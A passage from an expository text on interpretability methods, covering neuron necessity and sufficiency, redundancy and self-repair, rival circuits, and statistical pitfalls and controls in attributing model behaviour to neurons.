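A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if ablating the set damages the behaviour. In the notation of the completeness score, the damage is the metric in the intact model minus the metric without the set:

Damage = *m*(M) − *m*(not C)

A set of neurons is necessary if ablating all of them together does damage, and a single neuron is necessary if ablating it alone does. If ablating twenty neurons ruins a prediction, ablating the same twenty plus a thousand others will usually ruin it too, so a large set can be necessary even if most of its members do nothing. A set can also be necessary when none of its members is necessary on its own.

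### Two neurons that can each do the job

Suppose two neurons have activations *a* and *b*, and the output is min(1, *a* + *b*), meaning their sum or 1, whichever is smaller. Both activations are 1. The table compares this with another output, max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), which stays at zero until the sum goes above 1:

| What keeps working | min(1, *a* + *b*) | max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both neurons | 1 | 1 |
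| Only *a* | 1 | 0 |
| Only *b* | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With the "min" output, each neuron is sufficient but not necessary. Removing either one changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the output, so only the pair together is necessary. With the "max" output, each neuron is necessary but not sufficient. Necessity and sufficiency therefore need separate tests.

Ablating neurons one at a time gives misleading totals in both cases. Removing the pair lowers either output by 1, but the separate effects add up to 2 for "min" and 0 for "max".

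Both gradients of the "min" output are zero, because the sum is 2, well above the cap, and a small change in *a* or *b* doesn't affect the output. A researcher who relied on activation × gradient, or on single ablations, would discard the only two neurons that produce the output. Integrated gradients can find them, but only if the method scales both neurons together. As they go from 0 to 1, the output rises until both reach 0.5 and then stays flat, so each neuron's average gradient, and therefore its score, is 0.5. If the method scales one neuron while the other stays at 1, the output never changes and the score is zero.

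### The vowel neurons in every combination

The six neurons that favour vowels after "an" behave a lot like this. Shilov and colleagues took 100 prompts on which the group had passed their tests, and ablated everything else in the six layers apart from the always-on neurons. They then tried all 64 subsets of the six. The table identifies each neuron by its layer:

| Vowel neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
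|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron alone recovers most of the effect, yet dropping it from the full group makes almost no difference. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 together recover more than it does. They also recover more than the four neurons in layers 2, 8, 12 and 13, so the layer 5 neuron must contribute a lot, but it isn't necessary either. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". The neurons contribute unequally, and several combinations add up to most of the effect.

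Six neurons take part in handling "an", but more than one pair of them can do nearly all of the job, so it is hard to say which set is responsible. The experiment may understate the redundancy, because it kept all the other neurons in these layers switched off.

The group of seven neurons that helps the model copy names from the prompt is much less redundant. Removing one of them, in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. If the model was almost certain of the next token beforehand, a divergence that large means the token's probability fell below 0.1%. Perhaps the other neurons depend on this one, since it is in the group's earliest layer, but the experiment doesn't show that. Ablating each group's neurons one at a time would identify this neuron but miss all six vowel neurons.

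### Different rows that install the same refusal

Redundancy might also explain why two selectors can pick different neurons for the same job. An example comes from the other half of the audit by Eswar and colleagues, in which they tried to make chat models refuse harmful requests more often by zeroing the top-scoring rows of weight matrices. To score the rows, they used 64 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one, and estimated how much each row pushes the model towards an opening like "Sure" and away from one like "Unfortunately". A row scored highly if it did this more for the harmful requests than for the harmless ones, and lost points if it mattered for ordinary text.

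Before the edits, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 2% to 49% of harmful requests, depending on the type. The edits raised this to 82% to 95% for requests about hate and crime, whether the scores came from LRP or integrated gradients. Refusals of the paired harmless requests stayed at 8% or below.

Eswar and colleagues again compared LRP's rows with the same number of random rows from each layer:

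| Type of request | Refusals with LRP's rows zeroed | Refusals with random rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% |

The rates for LRP come from the best of 36 settings, so they probably overstate LRP's performance slightly, but this can't account for differences of 46 to 77 percentage points.

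The two attribution methods chose mostly different rows. Among the top 1%, the overlap (the number of rows on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was between 3% and 6% for every model and type of request. At 5%, about one row in ten on each list is also on the other. Two random lists would have an overlap of 0.5%. Noisy rankings probably aren't the main reason the methods differ, because LRP's lists for hate and crime in Qwen3-8B had an overlap of 44.5%.

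Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant and that many other edits would work too. They don't claim that their rows are necessary or unique. They call a set of rows sufficient if zeroing it is enough to install refusal, even if the rows couldn't produce refusals by themselves. In the "min" example, removing either neuron does nothing, but here removing either list has a large effect. That would also happen if the lists were successive steps in one process, since breaking any step would stop it. This alternative fits Llama-3.1-8B, where LRP favours rows in late layers and integrated gradients favours rows in early ones. It fits Qwen3-8B less well because both methods favour early layers there.

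The edits had substantial side effects, so the rows that install refusal clearly do other things as well. On a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. The edits for hate and crime also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, by 22 to 34 percentage points. Medical and legal requests needed more rows, and zeroing about 10% of them reduced GSM8K accuracy to zero.

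### When other parts make up for the loss

Sometimes a model seems to compensate for an ablated part, which is called self-repair. In the GPT-2 circuit for "When John and Mary went to the store", some previously quiet attention heads took over when the heads that normally supply the name were ablated. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) reports something similar in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a model to cope with missing parts. The paper also reports that late MLP layers push down the model's most likely token.

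Rushing and Nanda extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was imperfect and noisy. They traced part of it to a small number of "erasure" neurons and part to normalisation, which scales up what remains when a component's contribution disappears.

An erasure neuron counteracts the effect of an earlier component. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attention head adds 3.0 to the logit of the right answer, and an erasure neuron subtracts 1.0 in response. Ablating the head removes the 3.0 but also stops the neuron from subtracting 1.0, so the logit falls by only 2.0. This smaller drop can be mistaken for another part of the model replacing a third of the head's contribution.

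Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. They asked four chat models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each that carry much of the answer. In Llama-3-8B, the core is a single neuron in layer 18. Giving it the value it has on a matching statement with the opposite answer cut the model's preference for the right answer by 53%. (The swap also adds evidence for the wrong answer, so just removing the neuron's signal would presumably do less.)

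They then changed the core's signal gradually, using this scale:

λ = (new value − midpoint) / (normal value − midpoint)

The midpoint is halfway between the neuron's values on the two matching statements. So λ is 1 when the neuron has its normal value, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it has the value from the other statement. If later neurons were backups that switch on in an emergency, their contributions should stay flat until the core's signal became weak enough, and then rise. Instead, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

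Contribution = *c* + γλ

Here *c* is what the neuron contributes independently of the core, and γ measures how the neuron responds to the core. If γ is negative, Ahmad and colleagues call the neuron a counterweight. For example, with *c* = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, it contributes −1.0 in the intact model, 0.5 when the core's signal is removed, and 2.0 when the signal is reversed. Of the 81 later units they tested, 52 were counterweights, 16 moved in the same direction as the core, and 13 had no reliable relationship with it.

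The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the units because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the share of counterweights among them is weak evidence about neurons in general. But the same rule held for seven of the ten attention heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit, and all seven were counterweights.

The scale also shows a problem with zero ablation as a test of necessity. The neuron from the cabinet example has an activation of 2.0 for "keys" and 0.4 for "key", so the midpoint is 1.2. Setting the neuron to zero in the plural sentence gives λ = −1.2 / 0.8 = −1.5, which is a bigger change than swapping in the value from the singular sentence. In the singular sentence, λ = −1.2 / −0.8 = 1.5, so zero ablation strengthens the signal it was supposed to remove. Mean ablation avoids this problem here because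 the average is also 1.2, but neither method prevents self-repair, so a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a neuron contributed little.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one pair of the vowel neurons is sufficient. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many explanations can fit a behaviour perfectly. They used networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else deleted. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations, and found 536 on average, or about 45,500 across all the circuits.

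Many of these readings are incompatible. A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A", and these involve different intermediate steps. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number. Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only by a part that does nothing, but choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

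Chen, Jin and colleagues found rival circuits in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). They used learned on/off switches on the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks to find a small circuit for the "John and Mary" task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. Each circuit picked the right name every time with all other connections set to zero. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, compared with about 46 for two random sets of these sizes. They also found a circuit with just three connections. None of the three is indispensable, because the search still found good circuits after they ruled out any one of them.

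Chen and colleagues argue that many mechanisms for the task coexist in normal operation, unlike backups that only matter after damage. Their own figures suggest that these circuits are less independent than that. Removing the first circuit cut accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's connections remained. The second circuit scores 100% alone, so if it were an independent route that normally runs alongside the first, the model should still have got most sentences right. Perhaps the 96 connections the two circuits share are vital, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. The search also favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task, and optimising for this can find routes the model doesn't use, as happened with the pruned circuits described earlier.

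Circuits that look different can also implement the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model sees "A B C D … A B C" and has to predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, even when repeated searches used equally common tokens. But circuits found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones too, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared across most frequency levels recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect real differences in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules.

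This seems to be the better model for the vowel neurons. The pair in layers 5 and 14 and the pair in layers 5 and 12 are rival sets, but they share the layer 5 neuron and push in the same direction, so it would be odd to call them two mechanisms.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider both answers. One is that an explanation needn't be unique if it does what people need it to do, such as help them predict or control the model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Insisting on a unique explanation can even lead to a wrong one. If the output is min(1, *a* + *b*) and either input was enough to produce it, then crediting only *a* or only *b* would be misleading.

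The other answer is that people who ask how a model reached an output want to know what happened inside it, and two accounts with incompatible steps can't both be right about that. In practice, rival explanations that agree on every tested prompt can also disagree on new ones. Some of the pronoun circuits described earlier failed when both names had the same gender. This view requires stricter tests than the current ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, or to pass several different kinds of test.

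Whether a rival set of neurons undermines an explanation probably depends on what the explanation claims. The claim that certain neurons are enough to preserve the output remains true if another set is also enough. The claim that the model wrote "are" because of those neurons is stronger, and it isn't justified until someone has looked for other sets that are also enough.

### Neurons that every output needs

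Some tiny sets have the opposite problem. Nobody can doubt that they are necessary, but they are necessary for almost everything the model does.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked for "critical neurons" in 21 models. They added random noise to the input 100 times, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and ablated them from the top of the list until perplexity rose at least tenfold. This took between 3 and 45 units. Ablating three in Qwen2.5-72B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 22,000 and reduced its scores on seven benchmarks to zero. The search found the same units for any text longer than ten tokens. These units also showed redundancy, since ablating one alone did very little and the model collapsed suddenly once enough were gone. Most of them belong to the last weight matrix of an MLP block, so they seem to be coordinates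 of the block's output, not neurons in the sense used here.

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, instead gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, code and a problem in Chinese, and looked for neurons that were among the most active on all four. They count rows and columns of weight matrices as neurons, including those in attention. They identified 30 "keystone neurons" out of about 1.2 million in Llama-3.1-8B, and 90 in the chat version.

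Without the 90 keystone units, the chat model scored zero on all four benchmarks. Guessing would get about 25% on one of them, MMLU, so the model had apparently stopped giving usable answers. Removing 90 random units lowered its MMLU score only from 71.3% to 70.6%. Five separate groups of prompts produced almost the same list of keystone units, with an average overlap of 97%. Replacing the units' activations with their averages did as much damage as setting them to zero, so these units do more than supply a constant.

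The collapse is sometimes only partial. Qwen3-8B also scored zero on all four benchmarks, but its perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, so it could still predict ordinary text fairly well.

Removing the keystone neurons would probably stop Llama from reliably writing "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but it would also disrupt "is" after "The key to the cabinet", arithmetic, and answers in Chinese. These neurons therefore don't explain why the model wrote "are" rather than "is", just as a computer's power supply doesn't explain why a calculation gave 7 rather than 8. To explain a particular output, a set has to account for the difference between that output and the alternatives. Ablating the set should damage this behaviour much more than unrelated ones, or replacing its activations with those from the singular sentence should change the verb. Ji and colleagues see the stability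 of their list across prompts as evidence that keystone neurons are a real property of the model. They are probably right, but that stability is also a good reason to leave these neurons out of an explanation of any one prompt.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested whether circuits are specific to their tasks in this sense. Circuits made of neurons were specific, but circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks weren't, and these overlapped even for unrelated tasks such as addition and ARC (a set of science questions). Working with neurons may therefore make it easier to separate what one task needs from what every task needs.

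## How picking the top neurons can mislead

Choosing twenty neurons out of 458,752 is a very large search, even when a single backward pass produces all the scores. A good attribution method doesn't remove the problems that come with searching. Some neurons reach the top by chance, and their effects look too large if researchers measure them on the same prompts used to select them. People may also never see most of the high-ranking neurons, because software drops the ones without a clear and relevant label.

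### Chance

Suppose a researcher wants to find neurons that respond to plural subjects. For each neuron, they compare its average activation on plural and singular sentences, and divide the difference by its standard error. If no neuron in the model had anything to do with plurals, these scores would still vary, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For *N* independent scores from a normal distribution, the expected value of the largest is approximately:

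√(2 ln *N*) − (ln ln *N* + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln *N*)) + 0.577 / √(2 ln *N*)

With *N* = 458,752, this comes to 5.11 − 0.50 + 0.11, or about 4.7. Under pure noise, any particular neuron would score above 4.7 only about once in 770,000 tries, but the highest-scoring neuron would do so nearly half the time. The twentieth-highest score would be around 3.9. Pure noise would therefore typically produce a list of twenty neurons that all score about 3.9 or higher, even though such a score would be very strong evidence for a single neuron chosen in advance.

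The expected maximum grows very slowly with the number of scores. Counting each neuron separately at all five tokens of the cabinet prompt raises it only to about 5.0. A researcher can therefore correct for the search easily. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which here requires a score of about 5.2. Without correction, nearly 23,000 neurons would pass by chance.

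Real scores are neither independent nor normally distributed. Correlation between neurons lowers the expected maximum, while frequent outliers raise it, and Arora and colleagues found many outliers among attribution scores. So 4.7 is a rough guide to how high the top score could be by chance, not a threshold for real neurons.

Chance matters only when a score is used to estimate something more general. If ablating a neuron lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on "The keys to the cabinet", that result holds for this prompt no matter how many other neurons the researcher tried. Chance becomes a problem when the researcher then claims that the neuron handles plural subjects in general.

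*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analyses found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because they did not correct for the number of spots tested. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an older language model from Google, with random weights in place of the trained ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at *p* < 0.05.

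A correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations, so the paper calls this the easy case. In a harder case, a simple classifier trained on the random network's activations could also predict the sentiment better than chance. Random weights still pass on some information about which words are in the sentence, so the classifier's success probably wouldn't be luck, but it wouldn't reflect anything the network had learned.

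### Circularity

In neuroscience, measuring an effect on the same data used to select it is called circular analysis, or "double dipping". *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives an example in which researchers find no overall change in how strongly a population of brain cells responds after some manipulation. They then split the cells by their activity before the manipulation and find that the two groups changed differently. But cells that were unusually quiet at the first measurement tend to be less quiet at the second, even if the manipulation had no effect.

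The same thing happens to the top neurons in a ranking. Suppose each neuron's score is its true average effect plus noise from the particular prompts, both normally distributed around zero, with variances *T* and *E*. Then:

Expected true effect = score × *T* / (*T* + *E*)

If the two variances are equal, a neuron with a score of 6.0 will have an average effect of 3.0 on new prompts. Using four times as many prompts divides *E* by four, so a neuron with the same score would have an average effect of 4.8. The ranking can still be useful in either case, but the effect size from the original prompts is too high.

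Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, kept selection and testing separate. They studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which sometimes get stuck in repetition loops when asked for a long list. One model got about halfway through the 88 constellations and then gave "Volans" for all the rest. The researchers used eight prompts and eight random seeds to search for small edits that would stop the loops. In the smallest model, reversing the sign of a single neuron eliminated the loops on these prompts.

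They then froze the edits and tried six other prompts with new seeds. Across four models, the number of looping outputs fell from 46 to 12 out of 384, with two models accounting for most of the drop. This is good evidence that the edits have an effect on text that wasn't used to choose them. But four of the six prompts were paraphrases of the originals, so the test is stronger evidence about new wordings than about new kinds of list.

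The attribution rankings were much less stable. When Lazaridis and colleagues recomputed them on other looping outputs from the same prompt, the overlap between the top 100 neurons averaged about 10% in one model and 20% in another. A description of the top neurons would therefore have changed with the output used to rank them. Because of this, the researchers used attribution only to suggest candidates, and chose among these by running the edited models and counting loops.

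### Filtering, and the case of 9.8 and 9.11

Even an accurate ranking is of little use to people until someone reduces it to a few items they can read. In October 2024, Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for studying AI systems, released an interface for this called Monitor. It shows automatically written descriptions of neurons and groups neurons with similar descriptions.

Each of these steps can change the explanation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 220 high-ranking neurons affect how a model compares two decimals. Of these, 200 have vague descriptions like "digits and punctuation", and 20 have the description "Bible verses". A filter that favours specific descriptions would drop most of the 200, and the other 20 would form a neat cluster at the top of the screen. More prompts wouldn't help, because the ranking was right to begin with. (The descriptions can also be wrong,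 a problem for the next section.)

The main demonstration in Transluce's *Monitor* (2024) used a well-known mistake in which the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, tended to choose 9.11. The Monitor tool could rank neurons by how active they were or by their attribution to a chosen part of the answer, and the two rankings produced different clusters. The earlier comparison of scores suggests they would differ, since a neuron for the September 11 attacks can be highly active on "9.11" without affecting the answer.

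The cluster that mattered most was about Bible verses. This suggests an appealing explanation, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. To test it, Transluce set groups of neurons to zero and ran the model on 1,280 comparisons:

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 500 random neurons | 54% to 57% |
| 500 "Bible verse" neurons | 76% |
| "Bible verse" neurons combined with others | 77% or 79% |

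The write-up gives both figures for the combined intervention. They differ by only about 26 comparisons, and neither is clearly distinguishable from 76% on a sample of this size. Whichever is right, the additional neurons contributed little.

The improvement from 55% to 76% is far too large to be sampling error, which is about 1.4 percentage points at the baseline. The test also went well beyond the question that started the search, so circularity doesn't seem to be the main problem either. But Transluce warned that the intervention might be overfitted. If researchers try several themes and neuron counts, then report the best combination's score on the same comparisons they used to choose it, that score will be somewhat inflated, though probably not by 21 points.

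How the model used these neurons is much less certain. Transluce noted that they might just distract the model from the comparison, without the model treating the numbers as verses. The neurons are also polysemantic, so removing 500 of them affects other concepts besides Bible verses. For example, some could respond to any pair of numbers with a separator between them.

Transluce also pointed out that some clusters seemed irrelevant, such as one about climbing. But American climbing grades run 5.8, 5.9, 5.10, 5.11, so a climber would also rank ".11" above ".8". If the climbing cluster had raised accuracy, the grading system would have made an equally good explanation. People can easily find an explanation for almost any cluster after the fact, and which one they remember depends partly on which clusters the software shows them.

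A reader described a similar success in a comment on the letter in which Transluce's founders introduced the lab. Llama's initial answer was that "berry" contains no letter "r". Monitor showed clusters of neurons about currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed these neurons, the model's answer changed to two, which is correct. This was a single question with no control, so we can't tell whether suppressing some other cluster would have worked too.

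### Are random neurons a fair control?

The 500 random neurons in Transluce's test rule out the explanation that disturbing any 500 neurons makes the model better at comparing decimals. That is worth ruling out, but it's a fairly weak alternative, because many neurons are barely active on any given prompt and changing an activation from 0.01 to zero has almost no effect. The random set is also just 0.1% of all the neurons, so if 1,000 neurons mattered for comparing decimals, it would include only one of them on average.

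Other experiments suggest that random neurons are an easy control to beat. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) switched off a random 15% of neurons and found that performance stayed nearly the same in most cases. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons related to grammar, out of 458,752. Switching them off changed the grammatical category of the next word 41.2% of the time, compared with about 3.6% for the same number of random neurons in each layer. The difference is large, but switching off neurons that are highly active for reasons unrelated to grammar might also have changed the category more than 3.6% of the time.

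A fairer test of the Bible explanation would be to zero 500 neurons that are just as active on the comparisons and have equally large outputs, but whose descriptions are unrelated to verses, dates or numbers. If this also raised accuracy to around 76%, the descriptions would be irrelevant. If accuracy stayed near 55%, the explanation would be much stronger, although the result still wouldn't distinguish verses from other things written with a separator.

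### Later explanations of the same mistake

More recent work explains this mistake in several other ways that don't involve the Bible. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes it to tokenisation. The model receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", so it can go wrong by comparing the last tokens as whole numbers. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) argues that models represent a number digit by digit rather than as a single quantity. When Llama 3 8B compared whole numbers that differed in one digit, it was right 92% to 97% of the time, depending on which digit differed.

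The model may also contain the right answer but fail to give it. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), simple classifiers could often read off which of two numbers was larger from the model's internal state when its written answer was wrong. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered at about chance when the two numbers were within roughly 7% of each other. (9.8 is 7.6% larger than 9.11, so it falls just outside this range.)

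*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs*, a 15-hour personal project, traced a version of the mistake to particular neurons in Gemma-2-2B. The model nearly always said "Yes" to questions of the form "Is 9.11 > 9.8?", so it was right on 100% of decimal comparisons when the answer was "Yes" and on only 5% to 15% when it was "No". Ablating 50 of the 9,216 neurons in the last MLP block improved accuracy considerably. The author first chose and tested these neurons on the same data, then repeated the experiment with separate data for choosing and testing and got similar results. The bias towards "Yes" can't directly explain mistakes on questions that ask which number is bigger, so two versions of the same mistake may have different causes.

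*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) studied the same model as Transluce. Llama got the question wrong when the prompt labelled the question "Q" and the answer "A", but right when the prompt ended in "Answer:", so the numbers alone don't determine the mistake. Copying layer 10's attention output from the working prompt into the failing one corrected the answer. Sandoval concludes that the even-numbered attention heads in this layer compare numbers and the odd-numbered ones don't, and that any eight of the 16 even heads are enough to correct the answer.

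The evidence for this pattern is much weaker than the paper's 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials make it seem. Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next token, so running one prompt 1,000 times just repeats the same result. Makin and Orban de Xivry call this mistake inflating the units of analysis. The relevant unit here is a pair of numbers, and Sandoval tried five pairs. The model gave the wrong answer on two of them, and the correction worked on one. The model's architecture also doesn't distinguish even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones, so the pattern would have to hold for many more pairs to be convincing.

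These accounts could be partly compatible. Neurons that respond to verses, dates and version numbers might be part of why the model treats "11" as larger than "8". Researchers could separate the explanations by testing numbers that can't be verses, such as 153.8 and 153.11, since no book of the Bible has 153 chapters. If zeroing the "Bible verse" neurons helped just as much with these numbers, the neurons would probably have a more general role than their label suggests.

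### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

Many studies judge a ranking of neurons by how well the top ones predict some property, such as the tense of a verb. They train a classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the activations, rank the neurons by their importance to the probe, and measure the probe's accuracy using only the top ones. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified two problems with this method.

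One is that accuracy depends on the probe as well as the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov separated them by giving each of two probes the same seven rankings: those from three methods, the same three in reverse, and a random one. They did this for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, mainly in a multilingual version of BERT. (Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the vector for each word, not MLP neurons.)

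In almost half of the combinations, every ranking did better than random and every reversed ranking did worse than random, as one would hope. In the rest, one probe using a random or even a reversed ranking could beat the other probe using its best ranking. A researcher who tested each probe only with its own ranking would have mistakenly attributed the probe's ability to the ranking.

In some cases this happened because the better probe was memorising which words have which label. Antverg and Belinkov checked for memorisation with a measure called selectivity:

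Selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on random labels given to each word

A probe that can learn random labels almost as well as real ones has low selectivity, so its accuracy is weak evidence about grammar. In most of the tests, the more accurate probe was also less selective.

The other problem is that a neuron can hold information that the model doesn't use. To find out which neurons the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top-ranked neurons and looked at the word the model predicted. Setting neurons to zero was uninformative, since they could typically remove 200 to 400 of the 768 without affecting the output. They had more success with moving each neuron towards its average for a different value of the property:

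new activation = old activation + α × (average for the new value − average for the old value)

where α is larger for neurons higher in the ranking. They counted a success when the model predicted the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes". Moving the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in one layer did this 37% of the time, while setting the same 50 to zero never did.

The ranking that worked best here sorted neurons by how much their average activation differed between labels, without using a probe. It usually did worse than the other two rankings when the test was a probe's accuracy. The neurons that best predict a property therefore only partly overlap with the ones the model uses for it, and a researcher who wants to explain an output needs the ones the model uses.

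In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. They trained probes to detect wrong answers to medical questions, and measured how often a probe gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one (guessing would give 50%). For the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe did so 86.3% of the time, and a probe using 500 random neurons from the same layer did so 85.9% of the time. Selected neurons were better than random ones mainly in sets smaller than about 50, and the difference was gone by about 300.

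The top 300 neurons detect wrong answers well, but not because of how they were ranked. Reporting that result alone could wrongly suggest that the ranking mattered. Steering the selected neurons also did not reliably reduce wrong answers across 16 combinations of model and dataset.

### What each control rules out

A control is useful to the extent that it shares everything with the chosen set except the property the researcher wants to credit. No single control covers all of the problems above:

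| Control | What it can rule out | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | The effect exists only on the prompts that selected the neurons | Both sets of prompts share a shortcut |
| Shuffled labels, with the whole search repeated | A search this large finds scores this high in noise | The neurons respond to something that merely goes along with the label |
| Shuffled groups | Any high-ranking neurons from these layers would do | The group works, but its description is wrong |
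| Random neurons from the same layers | Disturbing these layers is enough | Any neurons this active would have the same effect |
| Random neurons matched for activity | Disturbing equally active neurons is enough | Other sets would work as well |
| The same method on a network with random weights | The method gives this result without any training | The trained network holds the information but doesn't use it |

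When testing with shuffled labels, it's important to repeat the selection as well as the final test. In the plural example, the researcher would randomly reassign the labels "singular" and "plural" to the sentences, score all the neurons again, and record the highest score. Doing this many times shows how high the top score gets by chance. Unlike the 4.7 calculated above, the result accounts for correlated neurons and outliers, because it uses the model's actual activations.

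Shilov and colleagues' shuffled groups rule out more alternative explanations than the layer-matched rows in the refusal experiments, which had to match only the number of rows in each layer.

Controls matched for activity are still fairly rare. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) has a good example, although with SAE features rather than neurons. The researchers found 26 features that seemed to help Llama-3.3-70B correct itself after steering pushed it off course. As a control, they ablated random sets of 26 features that were active equally often and strongly, using the same prompts and random seeds. Ablating the original 26 greatly reduced self-correction, while ablating the matched sets didn't reduce it at all.

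Researchers can also use controls that share the property they suspect is really responsible for the effect. Ji and colleagues tested whether their keystone neurons were important only because of their large weights by ablating the same number of other neurons with large weights. This damaged the model but didn't make it collapse completely. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) applies the same idea to a method with several parts by randomising one part at a time. One control replaces the neurons but keeps the number in each layer, another shuffles the labels, and a third keeps the number of interventions but changes which prompts receive them.

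Comparisons with random edits can also change a conclusion. Lazaridis and colleagues compared each of their edits with five random edits of the same type and size in the same layers. The chosen edits were clearly better at stopping loops for some models and settings. They were no better than random for one of the four models, and for another when it reasoned before answering. In those cases, the loops may have stopped because almost any disturbance of those layers would stop them.

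### Significance tests

Five random edits are enough to expose a bad result but not to establish a good one. If a researcher compares the chosen set with *B* random sets, the usual test gives:

*p* = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (*B* + 1)

With *B* random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (*B* + 1). This is 0.17 for five sets and 0.25 for three, however much better the chosen set is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 sets are enough to get below 0.05, and that many such controls need only one forward pass each. A researcher also needs to compare the chosen set's effect directly with the control's because, as Makin and Orban de Xivry explain, a significant effect for one and a non-significant effect for the other don't show that the effects differ.

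Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built a set of tests like this and applied them to six published circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. Researchers had compiled two of the circuits into tiny models by hand and discovered the other four in trained models. Three of the tests are strict:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit is about as likely to do better than the full model as to do worse.
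- Independence: without the circuit, the remaining model's performance is unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: no connection in the circuit matters as little as a random connection added to it.

The two compiled circuits passed all three tests. Of the discovered circuits, one for repeating earlier text passed independence and minimality, and one for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The other two, the "John and Mary" circuit and a circuit for comparing years, both in GPT-2 small, failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the "John and Mary" circuit and half from the year-comparison circuit with little effect on how well they matched the model.

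A more flexible test checks only whether a circuit matches the model better than random circuits do. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and required strong evidence that the published circuit matches the model better than at least 90% of all such circuits, so it had to do better in at least 96 of the 100 comparisons. The test gets harder as the random circuits get larger. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections, so they are clearly not arbitrary pieces of the model, although they failed the strict tests.

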